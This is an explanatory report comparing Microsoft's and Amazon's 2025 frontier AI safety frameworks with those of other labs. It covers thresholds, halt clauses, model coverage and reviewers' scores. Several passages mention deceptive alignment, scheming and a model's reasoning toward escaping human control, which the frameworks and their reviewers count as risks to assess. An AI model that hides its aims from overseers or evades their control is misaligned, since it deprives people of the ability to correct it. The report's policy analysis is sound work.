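# How Microsoft's and Amazon's February 2025 frontier safety frameworks were received

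## What did Microsoft and Amazon promise, and what did they publish?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for finding, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. These risks include a model guiding an amateur through making a nerve agent or helping a criminal shut down a power grid. Anthropic adopted the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and these two are commonly considered vaguer and weaker than the three older ones.

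### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories. In it, Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, said that companies should be transparent about managing AI risks and "honoring their global commitments". MLex (2025) reported that four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai) joined on 7 February 2025.

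Every signatory promised to publish a framework by the next summit. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, according to the blog post *Weekly Roundup (February 12, 2025)* (2025). Gladys Rama pointed out in AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* that the pledges are not legally binding.

The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. The companies agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose those thresholds, give specific examples, and monitor how close a model was to reaching them. They also agreed to describe their safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that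 make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The remaining paragraphs cover continued investment in this work, responsibility for it inside the company, public reporting, and the role of outsiders. Each company could choose its own thresholds, on the condition that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

The most demanding promise is in paragraph IV. A company would "further develop and deploy" its models only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds, and it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below them. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner, welcomed this in the UK government's press release as a commitment to halt models that present extreme risks. A company's halt clause is the passage in its own framework that adopts this promise.

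Microsoft's change log dates its first version to 8 February 2025, with the 8 still in square brackets. Amazon's document is undated, but its file name includes "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests that staff finished it between 7 and 9 February. Both companies therefore seem to have met the deadline a day or two early, but some other signatories did not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies in March 2025. In late 2025, METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed six signatories, including Mistral AI, as having published nothing.

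### Microsoft's framework, step by step

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is fourteen pages long and describes a two-stage assessment that most of the company's models never undergo. The models it covers first go through a broad screening. The most capable of them are then examined more closely, and Microsoft chooses safeguards based on the result.

Microsoft tracks three capabilities. The first is giving "significant capability uplift" to someone who wants to develop and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, where uplift means the ability a model adds beyond what a person could do with existing tools. The second is giving uplift to someone planning highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks. The third is advanced autonomy, a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks, including AI research, by itself.

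The screening, which Microsoft calls a leading indicator assessment, uses general benchmarks rather than testing for any of these directly. The benchmarks cover general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, long-context reasoning, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. The idea is that a model becomes strong in general before it develops a dangerous capability. Benchmarks have to be hard enough that the best models typically score below 70%. Microsoft screens any model that its teams are "optimizing for frontier capabilities", or that it otherwise expects may have them. It also screens any model whose pre-training (the first, bulk stage of training) takes more than 10^26 FLOPs (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing work). Microsoft concedes that computing power predicts ability only imperfectly, and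 promises to revisit this threshold. It screens models during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment. It then repeats the screening at least every six months, because fine-tuning and new tools can strengthen an old model.

Microsoft commits to the closer examination, the one stage of its framework at which it tests for weapons knowledge, hacking and autonomy, only for models with frontier capabilities. A footnote defines these as a "significant jump in performance beyond the existing capability frontier" in one of the six areas, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. The Seoul signatories had defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, in the wording of AGORA's copy. A Microsoft model that only matched its best rival would therefore be frontier AI by the Seoul definition but, on a literal reading of Microsoft's, could miss the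 closer examination. Microsoft might examine such a model anyway, but it has not promised to.

The "deeper capability assessment" is the most substantial part of the document. Evaluators must try hard to draw out everything the model can do (elicitation), by fine-tuning it for the task, connecting it to tools, optimising the prompts or setting several copies to work together. The effort should reflect the resources of the attackers Microsoft has in mind. Each evaluation comes with a written statement of its weaknesses. Outside experts take part "as appropriate". The evaluators then weigh their findings against factors outside the model, including how much the model adds to open-weights models that anyone can already download. Microsoft repeats the assessment at least once every six months.

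Out of this comes a score for each tracked capability: low, medium, high or critical. For CBRN weapons the ladder runs as follows.

- **Low:** the model does not respond, or responds with information "that is already publicly available".
- **Medium:** it provides "some assistance" to an existing expert, someone with PhD-level education in a related field, in developing a known threat.
- **High:** it gives "a meaningful uplift" to such an expert in developing and delivering a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person (Microsoft's example is a STEM education) with a known one.
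- **Critical:** it helps an expert towards a "highly dangerous novel threat", or "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one.

Levels like these are capability thresholds, which describe degrees of dangerous ability at which a framework requires extra safeguards. Microsoft may deploy a model rated medium or below under its ordinary responsible-AI rules. Deploying a model rated high or critical requires "Further review and mitigations", so the top two levels differ mainly in how closely Microsoft has to guard the model's weights.

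It is unclear how an evaluator should tell "some assistance" from "a meaningful uplift". Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as a source of flexibility while the science is young, which is reasonable but in tension with the Seoul condition that breaches should be assessable. Its autonomy levels are more concrete. They start at software tasks that take a human less than an hour, then move to tasks of a few hours, then to several days' worth of general human labour (or most coding at expert level), and end with a model that can "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" at a fraction of the human cost. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon puts a number anywhere on its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm.

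Microsoft describes two kinds of safeguards. Containment measures keep the model's weights from being leaked or stolen. For a high-risk model, they must protect against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", and the examples include encrypted weights, restricted access and staged break-in attempts. For a critical model, Microsoft says that more work is needed and that the requirements "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. Deployment measures protect against misuse of a released model. They include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for abuse, giving customers documentation, and releasing it to trusted users first. Once the safeguards are in place, Microsoft re-evaluates the model, and its risk score must fall to medium or low.

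In the last step, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, approve or refuse the model's release. Staff send them the scores from before and after mitigation, with a recommendation that must state that the risk is down to low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. Microsoft says it will publish the model's risk classification and information about the evaluations, and will discuss improvements to the framework every six months. The framework also provides for internal audit, board oversight and an anonymous channel for employees with concerns.

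### Amazon's framework, step by step

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) is shorter, at eight pages, and simpler. It has no screening stage or graded risk levels, only a single "Critical Capability Threshold" in each of three domains. Two of the domains, CBRN weapons and offensive cyber operations, are also on Microsoft's list. The third is automated AI research and development, where Microsoft has the broader category of autonomy. Amazon thanks METR for feedback on the framework.

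The fairest comparison is with the point at which Microsoft begins to require extra safeguards, its "high" level.

| Domain | Microsoft's "high" level | Amazon's single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Meaningful uplift to an expert with a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person with a known one | Expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
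| Cyberattacks | Uplift that helps a low-to-medium skilled actor carry out highly disruptive attacks, for example through newly found flaws | Uplift that lets a moderately skilled actor discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| AI research | Several days' worth of general human labour done autonomously, or the vast majority of coding at expert level | Full replacement of human researchers in building frontier models that pose severe risk |

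The thresholds are qualitative and can be compared only roughly, but the two companies' thresholds for hacking seem about equal. For AI research, Amazon's threshold is close to Microsoft's critical level, well above the level at which Microsoft starts to act. For weapons, Amazon's threshold is also nearer to critical than to high, and it leaves out a case that Microsoft includes, a trained expert who uses a model to make something new. Amazon's use of a single threshold has another drawback. The Seoul signatories promised to monitor how close a model is to a breach, but Amazon sets no intermediate level that would show when a breach is near.

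Neither company lists deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing its own aims. METR found this danger on Google DeepMind's list at the time. Addressing it requires assurance processes, which are methods for showing that a model is safe even if it might act against its developer's intentions. The closest either framework comes to this is half a sentence in Microsoft's about automated monitoring of a model's written-out reasoning.

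Amazon tests in two rounds. A "maximal capability evaluation" is meant to find the limits of what the model can do in the three domains. If the model has reached a threshold, Amazon applies safeguards and tests whether they are adequate in a "safeguards evaluation". The methods are automated benchmarks, attacks by in-house and hired specialists (red teaming), and uplift studies, which compare how well two groups of people do the same task, one with access to the model and one without. Amazon says less than Microsoft about elicitation and offers no detail on fine-tuning or tools. It also sets no fixed schedule. It evaluates models "on an ongoing basis", during training and before deployment, and again before any major update that could meaningfully raise their capabilities.

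Under Amazon's framework, if a model exceeds a threshold, the evaluation team reports it to the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership reviews the plan for safeguards, approves the safeguards, and then reads the safeguards evaluation "as part of a go/no-go decision". Amazon promises to publish information about the evaluations when it launches a frontier model and to revisit the framework at least once a year.

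Nearly three of the eight pages are a detailed appendix on security. It lists background checks for employees, hardware tokens that staff must use at least once a day, access records that data centres keep for at least ten years, and a network of decoy computers called MadPot that attracts attackers so that Amazon can study them. Almost all of it describes how Amazon already protects its cloud business. The company calls these practices a baseline for more advanced security that it is still designing for the capabilities at its thresholds. Amazon does not say what that security will consist of or which kind of attacker it has to stop, whereas Microsoft at least names an attacker for its high level. Amazon is probably good at security, but a reader of the appendix still wouldn't know what changes when a model crosses a threshold.

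### The halt clauses

Microsoft's framework ends its pages on safeguards with a promise to "pause development and deployment" if Microsoft identifies a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate". The pause would last until mitigation practices have caught up. Amazon's framework makes its promise near the start of its section on safeguards. If a model meets a threshold and the safeguards prove inadequate, Amazon "will not deploy the model" until it has found and applied better ones. Amazon doesn't mention stopping development.

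In its survey, METR lists Microsoft among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. It lists Amazon among those with conditions for halting deployment only, along with just one other company, Naver of South Korea. METR says conditions for halting development matter because continuing to train a model that is acquiring dangerous abilities is hazardous if the developer cannot protect the weights from theft, and because some problems, such as deceptive alignment, can only be caught during training.

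Microsoft's framework meets the Seoul wording, with a qualification. It covers both development and deployment. A pause is milder than not developing a model "at all", but it lasts until the risk is under control, so the practical difference may be small. The condition that triggers the pause is a greater weakness. A high score requires Microsoft to add safeguards before deployment, but training can continue in the meantime. Development stops only once Microsoft concludes that it cannot mitigate the risk sufficiently, and Microsoft decides what is sufficient. The Seoul text also left that judgment to the developer, but it allowed further development only after an assessment that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.

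Amazon meets half of the promise. It evaluates models during training but does not commit to stopping development based on the results. Its framework endorses the Seoul commitments on the first page, so the pledge on development arguably still stands. But signatories were supposed to publish frameworks showing how they had carried out the commitments, and Amazon's does not show this for the pledge on development.

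The clause is even narrower where Amazon says only that it will not "publicly" deploy or release a model. This may not matter much for weapons and hacking, since the most likely misusers are outside the company. It matters a great deal for the third domain, because a model that could replace Amazon's researchers would speed up AI development inside Amazon without a public release, and the halt clause would not clearly prevent that.

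### Whose models do the frameworks cover?

Both companies build their own models and run cloud platforms where customers use other developers' models. Amazon offers Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through Azure.

Amazon's framework explicitly covers only "frontier models developed by Amazon", a limitation repeated in the sentence that states its core commitment. This excludes Anthropic's Claude, which Amazon offers through Bedrock. In its OECD submission, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon describes itself as "both a developer and deployer of AI" and reports how it applies its safety framework to Nova, its own family of models.

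Microsoft's wording is looser and harder to interpret. The phrase "developed and deployed by Microsoft" describes the company's broader AI governance programme, of which the framework is one part. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to the OECD, places the framework in the context of "the development and deployment of highly capable AI models", without specifying whose. The computing trigger applies to "any model" above 10^26 FLOPs. Taken alone, that could include an OpenAI model that Microsoft only hosts.

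The rest of the text, however, suggests that version 1 covers Microsoft's own models. Microsoft writes of assessing "Microsoft's most advanced AI models". It screens during pre-training, which normally only a model's developer can do, and it promises to pause development, which a host cannot do on a developer's behalf. The one real ambiguity is whether version 1 also covers outside models that Microsoft's teams modify heavily, since they could then be "optimizing" them for frontier capabilities. Microsoft's revised text a year later, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), explicitly covers substantially fine-tuned third-party models.

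Hosted models still get some review. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft’s 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach* (2025) mentions risk checks before Microsoft deploys any major model, including those in its Azure OpenAI service. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments and have their own frameworks. So when a customer uses Claude through Amazon or an OpenAI model through Microsoft, the original developer's thresholds and halt clause apply.

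## What did AI Lab Watch, METR and other observers say?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, was one of the first to judge the two frameworks. Within days of their release, in the week of the Paris summit, he wrote that half of the companies that were supposed to publish a framework had done so, including Microsoft and Amazon, and that the new policies were "all vague and weak". The nonprofit SaferAI scored both frameworks in detail, but most other later reviewers either described them without judging them or left them out, so Stein-Perlman's short post has carried more weight than such posts usually do.

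### Stein-Perlman's argument

Stein-Perlman divides a framework into four parts: capability thresholds, a protocol for detecting when a model reaches them, a plan for responding, and accountability measures. He then describes a "maximally lazy" framework, which a company writes to look responsible without changing its behavior. Its thresholds are vague or extremely high, its tests are unspecified or poor, its response plan is a promise to make the model safe, and nobody checks. He considers such a document little better than a promise to deploy AI safely, and he thinks the new frameworks "are basically like that".

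He wants demanding but fairly specific standards instead. The thresholds should be low enough that safeguards are in place before a model can enable a catastrophe. The tests should be difficult, with good elicitation, and should cover scheming (a model secretly working against its developer) as well as weapons and hacking. A company should also say how it will know that its safeguards work. For example, skilled attackers could try to get dangerous help from the safeguarded model, and the company would count the safeguards as adequate only if the attackers fail or need so much effort that the model makes the harm no easier to cause. Finally, an outside auditor should see the evaluations and comment publicly on whether they are adequate.

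He explains his criticisms of each company in a few lines of a footnote. Microsoft promises "robust evaluation" without saying which tests it will use, and says it will respond to a dangerous capability with further review and mitigations. He finds its security measures underspecified, though he grants that they "take the situation seriously", and he finds its safeguards against misuse less substantive. He calls Amazon's thresholds "high and vague" and finds its evaluations and mitigations vague too, but he appreciates the list of current security practices at the end. He finds no real accountability at either company, and nothing from either on alignment (whether a model's aims match its developer's) or internal use of models.

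Much of this is right. Neither company names the tests that would show a model had crossed a threshold, and Amazon's thresholds for weapons and AI research are high. But he passes over some of the best material in both documents. He asks for good elicitation, and Microsoft's detailed commitment is close to what he wants. He also asks companies to say how they will judge their safeguards. Amazon does so briefly, and its example of adequate protection is that malicious actors cannot reliably draw out the capability. Amazon doesn't say what test result would be good enough, but this still goes further than only promising to make the model safe.

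Quoted alone, the phrase "vague and weak" makes the leading labs' older frameworks look better than Stein-Perlman thought they were. He calls frameworks in general "mostly toothless" and says only that some aspects of some older ones are "slightly better". He describes OpenAI's original framework, which the company replaced later in 2025, as "similarly vague" on thresholds, evaluations and responses, and credits the company mainly for tests it had actually run. He says Google DeepMind's "isn't really a commitment", although it does address deceptive alignment. He calls only Anthropic's "fine", with several reservations. So in February 2025 he rated Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks clearly below Anthropic's, but much closer to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's.

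The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reached a similar view on 19 February. It graded the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments on how well they had kept them. It found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, naming OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The announcement doesn't include Microsoft's or Amazon's grade.

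### The AI Lab Watch scorecard

Stein-Perlman also kept a scorecard, which looks much less favorable to Microsoft than his footnote. In July 2025 AI Lab Watch gave Microsoft 3% overall, compared with 17% for OpenAI, 21% for Google DeepMind and 27% for Anthropic. Amazon was not among the seven companies it rated.

The scorecard covers much more than frameworks. It rates companies in seven weighted categories on what they do about extreme risks, based on public information.

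| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 15% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% |
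| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 1% |
| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **3%** |

About three quarters of Microsoft's weighted score of 3% is credit for safety research, which has little to do with the framework. Its 1% for risk assessment accounts for more than half of the gap between Microsoft and OpenAI. That category measures whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and runs uplift experiments, so a company that has promised such tests but published few results will score badly however good its promises are. The leading labs do not score well on scheming or on extreme security, meaning protection against the most capable state hackers. In both categories, Microsoft ties with OpenAI and trails Anthropic by no more than three points. Together they make up a third of the total weight.

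Stein-Perlman, the scorecard's creator, didn't put much faith in the figures either. He writes on the site that he endorses "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights are largely judgment calls. His post introducing the scorecard, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, describes it as mostly "a collection of information". When a reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, someone replied that they were "much better than nothing". That seems fair, since a difference between 27% and 3% probably means something, but it is evidence about Microsoft's safety work as a whole and only weak evidence about its framework. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the scorecard in September 2025, so it doesn't cover anything Microsoft did later.

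### METR's overviews

METR's *Common Elements* survey is the fullest side-by-side description of the frameworks, but it is easy to misuse. METR looked for nine elements in twelve companies' frameworks, listed which companies had each one, and quoted the relevant passages. In both the March and December 2025 editions, METR found all nine in Microsoft's framework and eight in Amazon's.

| Element | Microsoft | Amazon |
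|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Present: four risk levels | Present: one threshold per domain |
| Security for model weights | Present: stricter measures at higher risk levels | Present: a general pledge and a description of current practice |
| Deployment measures | Present: refusals, monitoring, phased release | Present: filtered training data, moderation of inputs and outputs, resistance to harmful fine-tuning |
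| Conditions for halting deployment | Present | Present |
| Conditions for halting development | Present | Absent |
| Elicitation | Present: fine-tuning, tools, multi-agent set-ups | Present: "maximal capability evaluations" |
| Timing of evaluations | Present: includes a six-month cycle | Present: no fixed cycle |
| Accountability | Present: executive approval, internal audit, public reporting | Present: review by senior leadership, public reporting |
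| Updates to the framework | Present: discussed every six months | Present: revisited at least yearly |

METR doesn't rank the frameworks, so it didn't find Microsoft's and Amazon's weaker than the rest, or Microsoft's equal to the best. METR warns in its December edition that its work is "descriptive, not prescriptive" and that some of the policies differ substantially. Counting the nine elements as a score would put Microsoft level with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also have all nine, but also with G42, an Emirati company, and, in the December edition, Meta.

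METR marks an element as "present" whether a framework covers it in detail or only briefly. It credits both Microsoft and Amazon with elicitation, for example. From Microsoft it quotes a full paragraph on methods and the resources of likely attackers. From Amazon it quotes two sentences, only one of which is about finding the limits of what a model can do. METR is just as generous to the leading labs. It credits Google DeepMind with conditions for halting development based on a passage about when the company would consider a risk acceptable, which is not a promise to stop.

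This also explains why METR finds accountability in both frameworks while Stein-Perlman found no real accountability in either. METR counts stated intentions to set up internal or external oversight. Stein-Perlman wants outsiders who can see the evidence and say publicly whether it is good enough. Microsoft's auditors are internal, and Amazon's reviewers are senior leaders. Anthropic promised to commission an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, and METR quotes nothing comparable from Microsoft or Amazon. Stein-Perlman still saw "little accountability" at Anthropic.

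METR's survey shows that the two companies' documents have nearly all the usual parts of a framework. This is evidence that they aren't empty, but a list of parts can't show whether those parts are poorly filled in, which was Stein-Perlman's complaint. In the December edition, METR added passages from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and from SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company, which is one of the subjects Stein-Perlman found missing from both frameworks. METR cautions that a gap between a framework and a rule does not necessarily mean that a company is breaking the rule.

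METR is not a complete outsider. It introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and gave Amazon feedback on its framework. This did not obviously make METR lenient, since both editions record the gap in Amazon's halt clause.

### The reviews that left them out

In 2023, the British government asked six leading AI companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, to publish their safety policies. The government released 42 recommended practices on the same day, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with them in a rapid review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge. They concluded that the companies were not meeting the government's standard, and found Amazon's policy shorter and less detailed than the others. Those policies predate the Seoul commitments, so the finding is not evidence about Amazon's 2025 framework. Stein-Perlman also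 co-wrote the review, so two of the critical assessments of Amazon are not fully independent of each other.

By the time of the Seoul summit, one commentator was already complaining in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people paid "almost no attention" to what safety frameworks contained. The usual view was that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies did not. Microsoft and Amazon then published their own plans, but several of the best-known reviewers still didn't examine them.

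*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, April 2025) reviews the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but never mentions Microsoft or Amazon. Their frameworks were not too new to include, since Meta's and xAI's also came out in February 2025. The paper appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to be catastrophic, though pieces in the series represent only their authors' views.

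Collman and colleagues' main objections also apply to Microsoft and Amazon, although their paper doesn't cover either company. They argue that a developer should estimate the total risk it is creating, including from dangers it has not thought of, and state how much risk it will accept. They point out that NASA frequently publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. None of the five AI companies does anything like this, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon gives such a number. They also object that companies treat a passed test as proof that a capability is absent, when it may only mean that the testers failed to find it. Microsoft partly anticipates this objection by requiring a written statement of each evaluation's weaknesses.

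Microsoft would probably have come out ahead of Google DeepMind on its commitment to pause. Google DeepMind wrote that if its safeguards might not be sufficient, its response "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold. Collman and colleagues call this "alarmingly toothless", because "may" leaves the company free to carry on. Microsoft's halt clause is firmer because it commits the company to a pause.

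The best-known scorecard in the field didn't cover Microsoft or Amazon either, at least in 2025. For the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, a panel of experts graded eight companies. The Los Angeles Times reported the overall grades: C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, D for Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and D- for Alibaba Cloud. The same three companies ranked highest in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with Anthropic leading in five of six domains and OpenAI in risk assessment. Microsoft's and Amazon's absence from the 2025 index isn't evidence that their safety practices were weak, as a low grade would have been, and it leaves SaferAI's study as the main detailed comparison.

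## How did SaferAI score them against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, gave Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks 18% each. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains every score and quotes the passages behind it. The researchers first posted the study in December 2025 and later changed some of the scores. These figures come from the third version.

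### How the study worked

Stelling's team checked twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from a scheme that several team members had helped write, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four groups, each making up a quarter of the total score.

Risk identification covers whether a company lists known dangers, looks for unknown ones, and works out step by step how each could lead to harm (risk modelling). Risk analysis and evaluation covers risk tolerance, capability thresholds, how well safeguards must work at each threshold, and the halt clause. Risk treatment covers containment measures, deployment measures, assurance processes, and repeated testing. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what the company tells outsiders.

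A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for partly addressing it, 50% for a decent but incomplete treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was. One of them scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

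SaferAI scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks and assumed they would follow it. A company gets no credit for good practices that it leaves out of its framework, and loses no points for breaking a commitment. The study mentions that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results, but this didn't affect xAI's score.

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, before Microsoft and Amazon had published their frameworks. Those ratings covered all of a company's public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models. SaferAI then switched to rating frameworks alone because large companies publish more, which could have given them an advantage, and because a paper may describe something a company did only once. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Meta overtook Google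 DeepMind in the July 2025 ratings after scoring half as much in the previous round. Part of that change may be due to the new method. Google DeepMind objected that the ratings didn't take all of its safety work into account.

The five frameworks also date from different months. SaferAI compared Microsoft's and Amazon's February 2025 texts with Anthropic's May 2025 policy and the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025. Google DeepMind lost marks on several criteria by loosening its second version, so its lead might have been larger in February.

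### The scores

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | **34%** |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | **33%** |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | **20%** |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | **18%** |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | **18%** |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | **18%** |

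The overall score is the average of the four group scores, which count equally. Microsoft's is (7 + 13 + 28 + 24) / 4 = 18, Amazon's is (11 + 16 + 23 + 22) / 4 = 18, and Google DeepMind's is (22 + 21 + 27 + 11) / 4 = 20.25, or about 20.

All of these scores are low. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, and they calculate that a company that copied the best-scoring passage on every criterion would get only 51%. The scores are more useful for comparing companies than for judging whether any of them is safe.

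Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher than Microsoft and Amazon in all four groups, so they would stay ahead however SaferAI weighted the groups. Google DeepMind's lead over Microsoft depends on the weighting. It is 15 points ahead of Microsoft on risk identification and 8 ahead on analysis, but Microsoft is 1 point ahead on treatment and 13 ahead on governance. If treatment and governance counted double, Microsoft would lead by almost a point.

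Most of Google DeepMind's advantage comes from covering more kinds of risk. It includes harmful manipulation, which neither Microsoft nor Amazon tracks, and it sets levels for the kind of reasoning a model might use to escape human control. It scores 75% for coverage of known risks, while Microsoft and Amazon each score 25%. That criterion makes up 5% of the total, so the difference is worth 2.5 points, slightly more than Google DeepMind's whole lead. Broader coverage matters because a company is unlikely to manage a risk it hasn't listed, but it doesn't show that Google DeepMind's promises are firmer or more precise.

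AI Lab Watch, which also rated conduct and safety research, put Microsoft 18 points behind Google DeepMind, but the gap on the frameworks alone is about two points.

### Where Microsoft gained and lost marks

Microsoft's lowest score was 7%, for risk identification. SaferAI found no risk modelling in Microsoft's framework, which refers to "mapping, measuring, and mitigating risks" but doesn't trace how a model's ability could lead to an attack. The framework also gives no reason for leaving out manipulation and loss of control.

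SaferAI gives Microsoft only 10% for specifying how well its deployment measures must work, because an outsider can learn very little from the phrase "further review and mitigations". It gives Amazon 50% on the same criterion for its one example of adequate protection.

SaferAI also criticises Microsoft for omitting assurance processes, and gives it 5% in that area. This is a serious gap, but the leaders also score low. OpenAI has the highest score of all twelve companies at 30%, followed by Google DeepMind at 22%. Anthropic gets 14% and Amazon 10%.

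Microsoft does much better on testing for dangerous capabilities, scoring 50%, behind Anthropic's 64% but ahead of OpenAI's 36%, Google DeepMind's 24% and Amazon's 13%. This is partly because Microsoft repeats its tests every six months. OpenAI gets 0% for how often it tests, and Google DeepMind gets 10%. Microsoft also gets 75% for matching its elicitation to the resources of likely attackers, the same as Anthropic but below OpenAI's 90%.

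Microsoft's governance scores are also respectable. It gets 50% for internal audit, the highest of the twelve, although SaferAI couldn't tell whether the auditors would check that safeguards work or only that staff follow procedure. It has the highest score, 90%, for explaining its governance to outsiders. But it gets only 10% for external audit and 0% for both a management risk committee and a plan for escalating incidents.

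### Where Amazon gained and lost marks

Amazon's best result was 74% for containment measures, the highest of the twelve. Microsoft got 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Google DeepMind 25%. SaferAI was impressed by the detail in Amazon's security appendix and by its use of mathematical proofs to check critical software, such as encryption.

Amazon's containment score seems generous. The criterion requires containment measures defined for each level of danger, which Amazon's appendix doesn't provide. SaferAI assumed that Amazon's current measures would also apply to more dangerous models, then asked Amazon to explain how security would change for them. Containment measures make up a little over 4% of the total score and account for about 3 of Amazon's 18 points. If Amazon had scored 25% on containment, as Google DeepMind did, its overall score would be about 16%.

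SaferAI calls Amazon's use of only one threshold per domain a sign of immaturity. The criticism is fair, but Google DeepMind also uses single thresholds for most of its risks. SaferAI gives both companies 25% for their descriptions of thresholds.

Amazon states no risk tolerance beyond wanting to avoid "severe public safety risks". SaferAI gives Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic 7% each for setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and Google DeepMind 4%. None of the twelve companies states both how much harm it would accept and how likely that harm could be.

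Amazon's other weaknesses set it apart more clearly. It doesn't explain why it leaves out manipulation and loss of control, though Microsoft doesn't either. SaferAI also marks it down for its loose testing schedule and for saying little about how it elicits model capabilities. Amazon scores 0% for monitoring whether safeguards keep working, compared with 43% each for Anthropic and OpenAI, 23% for Google DeepMind and 4% for Microsoft. Testing safeguards once before launch isn't enough because new attacks may defeat them later.

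### The halt clauses

SaferAI gives Anthropic and OpenAI 50% each for their halt clauses, and Microsoft and Amazon 25% each. It scores Google DeepMind at 25% or below, and an appendix table that retains some older scores seems to list the company at 10%.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if its security was inadequate, and to withdraw a released model as a last resort. It replaced that policy in February 2026 with one that drops the promise to pause unilaterally. OpenAI commits to halting development at its critical thresholds, but doesn't address withdrawing a model already in use.

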